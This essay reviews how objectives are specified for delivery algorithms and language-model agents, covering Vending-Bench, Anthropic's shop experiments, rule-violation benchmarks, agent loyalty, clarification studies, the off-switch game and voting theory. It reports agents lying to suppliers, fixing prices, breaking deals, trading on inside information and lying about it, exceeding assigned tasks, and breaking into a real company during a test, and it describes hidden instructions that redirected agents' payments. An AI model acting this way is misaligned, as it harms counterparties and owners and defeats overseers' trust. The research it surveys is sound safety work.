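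Meituan promised in December 2024 to replace fines for late delivery with points and training by the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024). Regulators were running a campaign against the misuse of algorithms at the time. Ele.me signed an agreement with its riders in September 2025 that included phasing out fines for late delivery (Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late*). In August 2026, Meituan, Taobao Flash and JD.com's delivery service agreed to stop counting the time riders spend at red lights (Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights*, 2026).

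Pausing the clock at red lights removes one advantage of running them. Before the change, a rider with a 30-minute limit who waited four minutes at lights had 26 minutes for everything else, while one who ran them had all 30. But a rider paid per delivery can still fit in more deliveries by running the lights. Points could also keep up some of the old pressure if they affect a rider's pay or access to good orders.

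Published evidence of the results is mostly anecdotal. In May 2026, a rider told China Daily, a state newspaper, that the system now gave him six or seven orders at a time instead of up to 12. He also said that fines for late deliveries had ended early that year and that the roads had become less dangerous for riders. To confirm that riders are safer, the platforms would have to publish injuries per million deliveries from before and after the changes.

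### What frequent experiments can detect

Engineers don't need a perfect objective if they can test a rough one, see what goes wrong and change it within weeks. The ride-hailing tests partly support this argument. An early version of Lyft's program often recommended poor matches because it ignored some complications of the real market, and the engineers corrected it. DiDi's test showed that its program did worse in some small cities, which is useful to know before introducing it everywhere. Riders also cancel when they dislike a match, so at least some failures show up quickly in the data.

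An increase in rare injuries is harder to detect. Suppose that one delivery in 100,000 causes a serious injury and a new program raises the rate by 20%. In a test with a million deliveries under each program, we would expect 10 injuries under the old program and 12 under the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard, the test would need about 43 million deliveries under each program. Meituan handles tens of millions of orders a day, so it could run a large enough test, but only if it reliably recorded injuries. A smaller platform could not run one in a reasonable time.

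Switchback tests can also miss effects that build up over weeks or months. They solve the problem of shared drivers by putting every driver under both programs, often on the same day. A test can then measure total income in each period, but if some drivers fall behind over a month or leave the job, it can't show which program was responsible. A switchback test would have missed the delivery-time spiral for the same reason, because the spiral took months and depended on riders changing their habits. Assigning whole cities to one program for several months would catch more of these effects, but the estimates would be less precise because there would be fewer cities to compare.

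Experiments also don't correct a misaligned incentive. If a change lowers drivers' hourly pay and raises the company's margin, a perfectly accurate test will show both effects, and the company may still adopt the change. This seems to me a more serious limit than the statistical ones, because better experiments would only help the company find such changes faster.

People outside the company can check some of what it leaves out. In *FairFare*, Calacci and Nagaraj Rao (2025) worked with a Colorado drivers' union to build a tool that collected data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers to estimate the platforms' cut. Organisers said it helped them pass a state disclosure law, and the EU's platform work directive also requires more openness. But drivers who pool their receipts can't learn what the program causes, because only the platform can switch it on and off. A regulator that wants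 to know would have to make the platform run that test and publish the effects on hourly pay and injuries.

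## Language-model agents with loose business goals

Lyft's and DiDi's engineers had to turn everything they wanted from a match into numbers, but the owner of a *language-model agent* can state a goal in words. Such an agent is a large language model that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as search, email and payments. Its owner might tell it to run a shop at a profit. That instruction doesn't mention spoiled food, taxes or refunds, but a model trained on a great deal of text about shops has learned that shopkeepers have to deal with all of them.

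### An instruction in place of a formula

The best argument for these agents is that they can fill the gaps in an objective as a sensible employee would. Unlike Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's box-moving robot, a language model can infer that people don't want their vases broken. An instruction can also be much shorter than the safe formula that Marklund and colleagues describe, if the model has most of the information the formula would have to spell out. The owner doesn't have to foresee every problem, because the model can infer what the instruction means when a supplier goes bankrupt or a customer falls ill.

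A model can repair an incomplete objective only if it knows the unstated terms and acts on them even when doing so costs money. Recent experiments suggest that acting on them is harder than knowing them.

### A simulated vending business

Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that has AI agents run businesses to find out what goes wrong. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for one year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers complaints, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The instructions say that the model will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to and trade with each other, but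 each is scored separately.

GPT-6 Astra leads the solo version with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports on three other new models. None of them colluded with its rivals in four Arena games, but all three deceived suppliers. The table compares them with some earlier models, using balances from the solo version and conduct from either version.

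| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented past prices and misled suppliers about agreed terms |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids, ignored valid refund claims, broke deals with rivals |
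| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Fixed prices and lied about paying refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices and lied about paying refunds |

In an Arena series in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 sold no water overnight and matched the price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

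Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in this series, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It also went beyond its task, which was to manage one machine. It began selling stock to its rivals, offered discounts only to those who followed its retail prices, and planned a second machine.

Bad conduct didn't clearly earn the agents more money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol still finished ahead, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's roughly $7,000. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 in April, using tactics that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as clean. Altman has an obvious interest in that description, though he was citing Andon Labs' results.

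By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, no longer used most of its predecessors' deceptions and earned less. But it used about five times as many words of private reasoning as Opus 4.7 at the highest setting, so it had to condense its memory of past events more than twice as often. Forgetting may have reduced its earnings more than honesty did. It still fixed prices occasionally, and Andon Labs judged from its written reasoning that it was "well aware of what it is doing".

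The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, tested in June, lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate his prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 were more favourable. According to TechFeed, they found less deception than in any of the company's other recent models, days before Andon Labs published its results. Both findings could be accurate, because a model may be honest in most conversations and still lie in a long negotiation where its score depends on the price.

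### Shops with real customers

Agents running real shops have mostly had a different problem, losing money. In spring 2026, Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card to open a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says Luna manages two employees and sells snacks, candles and books. The rent is $7,500 a month, so a year's rent would take 90% of the budget. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a local reporter's account from September, describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Many new shops with human managers also fail, and Andon Labs says it opened this one to learn what agents can't yet do.

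In December 2025, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a Claude agent that ran a kiosk in their newsroom, with a second agent as its chief executive. The journalists talked the kiosk agent into giving away its stock. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon ran out of money.

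Anthropic's report *Project Vend* describes similar behaviour earlier that year in a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's office for about a month. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave staff a 25% discount even though nearly all its customers were staff. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. But it refused orders for dangerous goods, so it followed some unstated requirements well.

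Anthropic gave the shop newer models and better tools, and reported in December 2025 that loss-making weeks had become rare. It credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A supervising agent helped less, because it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. The agents still missed legal limits that any competent manager should check. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. The shop's agent also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

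In these shops the agents favoured customers over the owner, whereas in Andon Labs' simulations they favoured the owner over customers and suppliers. Anthropic suspected that training its model to be a helpful assistant had made it too ready to please people. An instruction that mentions only the bank balance may make a model favour the owner too much. A loose goal allows both errors, but the contrast isn't a trend over time, because the shops and the simulations used different models and instructions.

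Real businesses have also given agents fairly little money to lose. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI-related companies. Together, the machines took in a little over $14,000. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people filled the machines.

### Agents on both sides of a market

An agent that bargains with other agents can lose money even if everyone behaves honestly. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a marketplace called Project Deal for 69 employees with $100 each. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then negotiated without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In some versions of the experiment, Anthropic gave some participants its strongest model at the time and others a smaller one. The stronger model typically got prices two or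 three dollars better, but the people with the weaker model rated their deals as about as fair.

Microsoft researchers tested a larger market in *Magentic Marketplace* (November 2025), with 100 simulated customers and 300 simulated businesses such as restaurants. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase by how much the customer valued it, minus the price. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the highest possible total score.

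The agents did much worse under ordinary conditions. They usually took the first acceptable offer, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times larger than offering better quality did. A business that noticed this would have a good reason to reply faster instead of improving its offer, much as trading firms compete to be milliseconds quicker. Longer lists of businesses also made the results worse, even though a longer list can only add better options. As the lists grew from 3 businesses to 100, GPT-5's total fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 and Claude Sonnet 4's from about 1,800 to 600.

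Some of the simulated businesses tried to manipulate customers with fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions. The strongest hidden instructions redirected all payments made by GPT-4o and some small open models. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every kind of manipulation, although it was among the worst at handling long lists. Its results show that skill at choosing and resistance to manipulation don't always go together, though every model in the study has since had stronger successors.

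### When a target conflicts with a rule

A shop's instructions often leave the rules unstated, but other experiments state a rule and then give the agent a target that is easier to reach by breaking it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, December 2025) describes one such experiment, with 40 scenarios that each give the agent a performance figure to improve. In one, an agent organising vaccine deliveries can meet its punctuality target by falsifying drivers' rest records. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to achieve the result and another that says only that the agent's performance depends on it.

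The 12 models broke the rules in 1.3% to 71.4% of runs, and nine of them did so in 30% to 50%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, although both were among the most capable models at the time. When asked separately to judge such actions, models often condemned what they had done under pressure. This is strong evidence that knowing about an unstated term is not enough to make an agent follow it.

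In the best-known early case, from November 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage shares for an invented firm. The agent's manager wrote that the company was doing badly, the agent's searches for good trades failed, and then a colleague told it about an unannounced merger. Although the agent had been told that management disapproved of trading on such information, it did so in about three quarters of runs, and usually gave the manager a false reason afterwards. It broke the rule less often when the researchers reduced the pressure. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its successors seem to have no common tendency. In the 2025 benchmark, some almost always kept to the rule and others broke it more often than not.

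### Finding the best option

Even without any conflict, an agent can disappoint its owner by not searching well enough. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) isolated this ability with 281 travel-planning tasks. In a typical task, a user wants the cheapest flight and hotel for a five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone in August, with a budget of $2,200. The budget and dates are constraints, and the price is the objective function. The agent searches a database of real hotel and flight offers, and the researchers check its plan against every possible combination. A plan counts as *feasible* if it meets all the constraints, and near-optimal if it also ranks in the top 5% or 10% of feasible plans.

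Leading models found a feasible plan in 70% to 90% of tasks but a near-optimal one in only 20% to 60%. They rarely misused the search tools. Their main weakness was stopping too early, and some also handled large amounts of information badly. In a case study of a Yellowstone trip, GPT-5 compared midweek departures throughout August, while Claude Sonnet 4 tried two arbitrary dates and then booked a hotel that did not match the flight.

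Stronger models do better, with Claude Sonnet 4 reaching the top 10% in about 40% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 57%. When Sonnet 4.6 could write programs to search the database systematically, its rate rose to 66%. The objective was known, so a conventional optimiser that examined every combination would have scored 100%, as the researchers' own solver did. The natural remedy therefore seems to be to have a program do the search while the language model finds out what the user wants.

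A ranking can exaggerate the loss, because a plan outside the top 10% might cost only a few dollars more than the best one. Users can't easily see the problem, because a plan that fits the budget looks fine to someone who hasn't seen the cheaper ones. Simulated users who asked the agent to double-check its work didn't get significantly better plans.

### Serving the right side

An agent that searches perfectly can still give the other side an advantage. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) tests whether agents protect their principal when they deal with someone whose interests differ. Suppose an agent is negotiating the rent on a flat for a tenant, and the landlord asks how flexible the tenant is. An honest, helpful reply could reveal the most the tenant can pay. Ordinary training for helpfulness and honesty doesn't specify which of the two people the agent should help.

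In the first test, another language model plays the landlord and tries to work out the tenant's private facts from the agent's reply. Each fact has a severity of 1, 2 or 3, and the leakage score is the share of the total severity that the landlord recovers. For example, if the private facts are the tenant's budget (3), moving deadline (2) and dislike of the other flats (1), and the landlord recovers only the budget, the score is 3/6, or 50%. In the second test, an agent has to make a decision, such as which investment to recommend, and is given invented endorsements or false urgency. The correct choice is the one the genuine evidence supports.

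| Model | Progress on the task | Leakage | Correct decisions despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.8% | 11.3% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.0% | 19.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 37.0% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after loyalty training | 62.8% | 5.6% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.5% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after loyalty training | 59.5% | 19.0% | 65.7% |

The large commercial models did better than the small open ones on every measure, so more capable models appear to be more loyal. But the companies that make the large models also train them differently, which could explain the gap. To separate the two explanations, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems. This made it better at mathematics but worse on both loyalty tests. Training on harder mathematics slightly improved its score on the first test but substantially worsened its decisions.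 Training for loyalty directly worked much better, and afterwards the small Llama model leaked less than Claude Opus 4.8.

Telling a model to be loyal is less dependable. When told to, GPT-5.5 leaked less but made slightly worse decisions, and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more. Even after loyalty training, agents tended to disclose too much, for instance by supporting a reasonable request with a private fact that nobody had asked for.

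The training reward is the agent's progress minus half its leakage. A reply that achieves everything and reveals everything scores 0.5, while one that achieves a third of the task and reveals nothing scores 0.33. A tenant with a tight budget might prefer the second, so the researchers had to choose how heavily the loyalty objective penalises leakage. They also designed the tasks so that an agent never needs to reveal the private facts. Real negotiations are harder, because a tenant may have to mention the moving deadline to get the right flat.

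An agent can be loyal to its principal and still treat other stakeholders badly. One that invents a lower bid to get a discount from a supplier is arguably serving its owner, unless the supplier finds out. Huang and colleagues checked a sample of replies and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates before and after training. Agents can therefore learn to keep secrets without lying more, although a single reply gives them less opportunity to lie than a year of negotiation would.

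### How much weight the simulations can bear

The most serious objection to Andon Labs' results is that its instructions invite ruthlessness. An employee told to "make a profit" can still act with ordinary decency, but a manager who says that only the bank balance counts comes close to ruling that out. The Arena's instructions go further by threatening agents that earn too little with shutdown, according to the web page *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. Lying under such instructions is weaker evidence of how a model would behave in a shop with a sensible owner.

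The objection doesn't invalidate the results, though. All the models had similar instructions, yet Opus 4.8 lied much less than Opus 4.7, so the wording doesn't fully determine the conduct. In Li and colleagues' milder scenarios, the agent only has a performance figure to improve, as many human employees do. Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment also showed that a harmless-looking change of wording can lead to worse conduct. A more useful experiment would run the same business under several instructions, including one to treat suppliers honestly, and measure how much each costs in profit.

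Another objection is that the models know they are in a simulation, as Andon Labs acknowledges, and might act more honestly in a real business. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, replies that people reliably distinguish games from life but nobody has established that models do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, during a security test, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Recognising a test could also make a model behave better, so simulations could either overstate or understate misconduct in real use.

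The samples are also small. The five-run averages for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 differ by $245, far less than the margin of error Andon Labs gives for either. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games in September, but if three equally good models played four games, one of them would win at least three about a third of the time. The absence of collusion in those games is also weak evidence, because a model that colludes in a quarter of its games has a 32% chance of not colluding in any of four. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers regard Vending-Bench as closer to a set of individual observations than to a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness.

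### The agents on the four tests

Average results have improved quickly. The best solo balance nearly doubled between Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, and agents now plan trips better too. There is less evidence of improvement in real shops. The simulated average also counts only money, so it does not fall when a customer never gets a refund.

A handful of runs per model is too few to establish how often the worst results occur. The simulation also limits the loss from complete failure to $500 and some unpaid fees, while a real owner can lose much more. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed minimum prices with a simulated competitor. If an agent did this with a real one, its owner could face prosecution, and the bank balance wouldn't reflect that risk until the case began.

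Stronger models are clearly better at searching under stated constraints, but conduct has not improved steadily across the Claude models. It got better with Opus 4.8 and worse again with Fable 5 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 then avoided collusion but still lied to suppliers. Together with the success of loyalty training in small models, this suggests that conduct depends more on what developers train for than on how strong the model is. This is mildly encouraging because developers can change the training, but an owner can't assume that the next model will behave like the last one.

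People quickly noticed the newsroom kiosk's visible failures, such as the fish, but lies that make money are harder to notice. A supplier can't check whether a rival bid exists, and Project Deal's participants didn't realise that a weaker agent had cost them money. Language-model agents are easier to check than a neural network that sets prices, because they negotiate in writing and often write down their reasons. Andon Labs found most of the misconduct by reading those records. A shop owner could also have a second model read them, but an owner who is pleased with the profits has little reason to do so.

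## Learning the objective from people

Andon Labs' agents treated the bank balance as the goal itself. Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have argued since 2016 that a program should treat a stated goal as evidence of what the person it works for wants, and remain uncertain about that person's other wishes. A shop agent built this way would have a reason to ask the owner before lying to a supplier, because the owner might object.

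### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a program act in the same world, and the program's reward is whatever the person's reward is. That reward depends on θ, a description of what she wants. The game has three steps, and the last two repeat:

1. The person knows θ, while the program has only a probability for each possible θ.
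2. Both see the state of the world and choose an action.
3. The program sees what the person did and revises its probabilities.

In the paper's example, a person can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The program can then make 90 of one or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The program infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the program makes 50 of each, worth 50.

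A person gains by teaching a program what she wants, so the program can misread her if it assumes people always do what is best for them at that moment. There is a similar gap between what ride-hailing drivers do and what they want when they accept unwanted jobs for fear of losing later ones.

### When a question is worth its cost

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simpler case. The program can carry out a plan, drop it, or propose it and let the person decide. Suppose the broker's program could earn the pension fund an extra $3,000 today by posting large visible orders. It estimates an 80% chance that the fund has nothing more to sell. If the fund does have more to sell, other traders will notice the orders and the fund will lose $10,000 next week, a net loss of $7,000.

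Acting at once gains an average of 0.8 × $3,000 − 0.2 × $7,000 = $1,000, and dropping the plan gains nothing. If the program asks the fund's manager first and the manager answers correctly, the fund gets the $3,000 when the plan is good and avoids the loss when it is bad. The average gain is then 0.8 × $3,000 = $2,400, which is $1,400 more than acting at once. If answering takes $200 of the manager's time, the program should still ask. With these amounts, asking is the best option whenever the chance of a loss is between about 3% and 93%.

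The result depends on the quality of the manager's answers. If she is wrong 10% of the time, asking is worth $2,020 before the cost of her time. If she is wrong more than about 32% of the time, the program does better to act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also prove that a program that is certain of the goal has a reason to bypass anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a program will defer to a fallible person only if it is uncertain. Too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a program that constantly defers is too inefficient to be useful, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out.

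The program also has to be uncertain about the right things. If it assigns only a 1% chance to the fund having more to sell, it calculates that asking is worth $70 and doesn't ask, even if the real chance is 20%.

### Reading a formula as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest where the right doubts could come from. Their designer, Alice, writes a formula for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt. She never thinks of lava. The program works out what she might have meant:

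1. It takes Alice's formula and the maps she had in mind when she wrote it.
2. It considers other formulas that she might really have wanted.
3. For each of these, it calculates how well the robot's behaviour on Alice's maps would have scored.
4. It gives more probability to formulas under which that behaviour scores well compared with the alternatives.
5. On a new map, it chooses a route that does well even under the worst of the plausible formulas.

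In step 4, the probability that Alice would write a given formula is proportional to exp(β × score), where a higher β means a more careful designer. Her maps contained no lava, so a formula that penalises lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it. The program can't rule out the formula that penalises lava, so it goes around the lava.

This reasoning might have helped in the flash crash. On ordinary days, selling 9% of total trading volume probably leads to much the same sales as selling in proportion to demand from buyers who intend to hold the contracts. When traders began passing the same contracts back and forth, the two rules implied very different sales. A program designed to allow for either rule could have slowed down or asked its owner which one was intended, but only if someone had included demand from long-term buyers among the factors it could take into account.

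Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds, where it avoided lava much better than a robot that took the formula literally. They acknowledge that a program this cautious would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. Their model assumes that designers make honest, random mistakes. If a broker had added a bonus to the formula for a venue that pays the broker, the program would treat the bonus as evidence of what the client wants.

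### Modelling a real person

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a program to help build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person can see a plan of the house, but the program has to infer it from what she builds. With a simulated person, the program built about a quarter of the house and reduced her own building actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for a program trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

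To train such a helper, the researchers needed a model of how people behave, and the standard assumption that people pursue their goals efficiently worked badly. Simulated builders based on it had finished at least 96% of a house after five minutes, while real people had finished 42%. A model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions was much closer to real people. However, all these people had a definite plan in front of them, whereas a shop owner has none and may not know that she objects to a sales tactic until she sees it.

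### Two remedies and what they assume

The two remedies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, leaving unmentioned attributes unchanged and updating the proxy, both rest on strong assumptions. The first requires the program to hold constant things that nobody has listed for it, which the researchers admit is difficult. It also requires the proxy to value the listed attributes exactly as the principal would with everything else at its current level.

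Updating the proxy regularly guarantees nothing by itself, because the program could ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before the first update. The safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add assumptions. The program must be efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for the proxy. The principal must always choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources. The program must also change the world slowly enough that little changes between updates.

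Neither remedy guarantees the best outcome alone, but a combination provably does. At each step, the proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the program leaves the others unchanged. In the paper's recommender example, revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7. The program first optimises revenue and diversity together, which brings both to 5 and raises utility from 16 to 18. It then does the same with engagement and well-being, and utility reaches its maximum of 20. However, this procedure requires the designers to know how much an extra unit of well-being is worth, and they had left well-being out because they could hardly measure it.

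### Do language models ask?

Language models make it easy to revise an objective because they can ask questions in plain words. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removed details from office, coding and tool-use tasks and let five models question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its tool-use runs, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any on the coding tasks. With full instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every tool-use task in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% when details were missing and 78% when it could ask about them.

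Models also ask fewer questions when asking would burden the user. With a user who was waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions, which raised its score by 25.6 points. When the researchers told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and its score rose by 16.7 points. But models often ask late or not at all. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through the work on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, and its first question came 50% of the way through on average. An agent that trades or sends emails may have done something irreversible by then.

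Newer models still have trouble with one kind of gap. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks with different information missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column estimates what would have happened with full answers.

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Finished within the constraints | Estimate with answers |
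|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal usually fails to finish, which alerts its owner, whereas one that doesn't know a constraint breaks it and still finishes as often as usual. The zero is partly a result of the test's design, because an agent can hardly be blamed for breaking a rule that nobody mentioned. The 3.2% is more worrying, because it is so low as a result of the agents seldom asking what they were allowed to do. Even when the instructions mentioned the constraints vaguely, the success rate was only 33.7%.

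The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how often agents ask for clarification. With one program, agents asked in 27% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 9% to 11% for the other three. Higher stakes may not make agents more careful. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that coding agents responded only weakly to cues about how much of a computer system an action could affect.

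*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that instructing models to ask clarifying questions was not enough, because they either asked about everything or asked vague questions. The paper's training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A separate reward teaches the model to ask only when a request is ambiguous. The method suits tasks with a known correct answer, but an instruction such as "run the shop well" doesn't have one.

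### Finding out what people want from a market

The best rules for a matching platform depend partly on how well people can describe what they want. The economist Peng Shi found that central matching works well when preferences are easy to describe but fails when they are not, which helps to explain why many platforms let customers search. In Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, Rohit Krishnan and a co-author simulated the effects of using language models for *elicitation*, or finding out what people want.

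Each simulated customer had six hidden weights for the qualities of a service provider, such as a builder. The customer either filled in a standard form or wrote a free description, from which a language model or a simpler program estimated the weights. Then either the customer contacted providers one at a time or the platform chose a match. The researchers scored each match by its value under the customer's true weights, minus a penalty for searching.

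AI-assisted elicitation improved the matches and allowed central matching to beat search in cases where it otherwise would not, especially when each search step took a lot of the customer's attention. Most of the gain came from reading the free text well. Follow-up questions added little, though better prompts might have changed that. When every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss.

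This was an informal study on a blog, with AI agents playing both the customers and the providers. The researchers assigned the customers exact preference weights, so the simulation can't show that real people's preferences are so definite. Adding random noise to the preferences made little difference, but when a person changes her mind after meeting a builder, the change isn't just random noise. Prices also give more influence to people with more money, which is easier to accept when hiring builders than when allocating school places.

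### From one person to many

Suppose a program has learned exactly what each of three committee members wants an organ allocation rule to favour.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgency | Survival | Distance |
| 2 | Survival | Distance | Urgency |
| 3 | Distance | Urgency | Survival |

Two of the three prefer urgency to survival, two prefer survival to distance, and two prefer distance to urgency. Whichever the program chooses, a majority would prefer one of the others. Asking more questions won't help, because the program already has everyone's full ranking.

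In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also meet these conditions:

- if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too;
- the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
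- no one person's preferences always prevail.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related theorem. If a rule picks one winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and people may rank the options in any order, then either one person always decides the winner or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

Both theorems allow people to have any preferences at all, but real disputes are often more orderly. If the members disagree only about the weight for distance, and each likes a weight less the further it is from her favourite, majority voting can't produce a cycle. With favourites of 10%, 15% and 25%, a majority prefers 15% to either of the others. If the rule picks the middle favourite, nobody can gain by lying about her own. Similarly, deferred acceptance can be strategy-proof for students because it assumes that each student cares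 only about her own place.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If people could report how much they care on a common scale, a program could add up the numbers. However, nobody can easily check that one person's 10 means the same as another's, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) explores a partial remedy. In its game, people first reveal their preferences by choosing options that affect their own payoffs, so they get less if they mislead the program.

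### What pooled comparisons lose

Developers of language models often ask many people which of two answers is better. They use the results to train a *reward model*, which scores each answer, and this score becomes the objective function. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that if the data leave out whatever makes people's preferences differ, the scores can rank answers as a *Borda count* would. In a Borda count, an option gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

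Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. A Borda count, which gives two points for first place and one for second, gives B 7 points, A 6 and C 2. B comes first although most people prefer A. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two. The Borda count therefore breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third, and a developer can change which answer scores highest by changing which other answers people rank.

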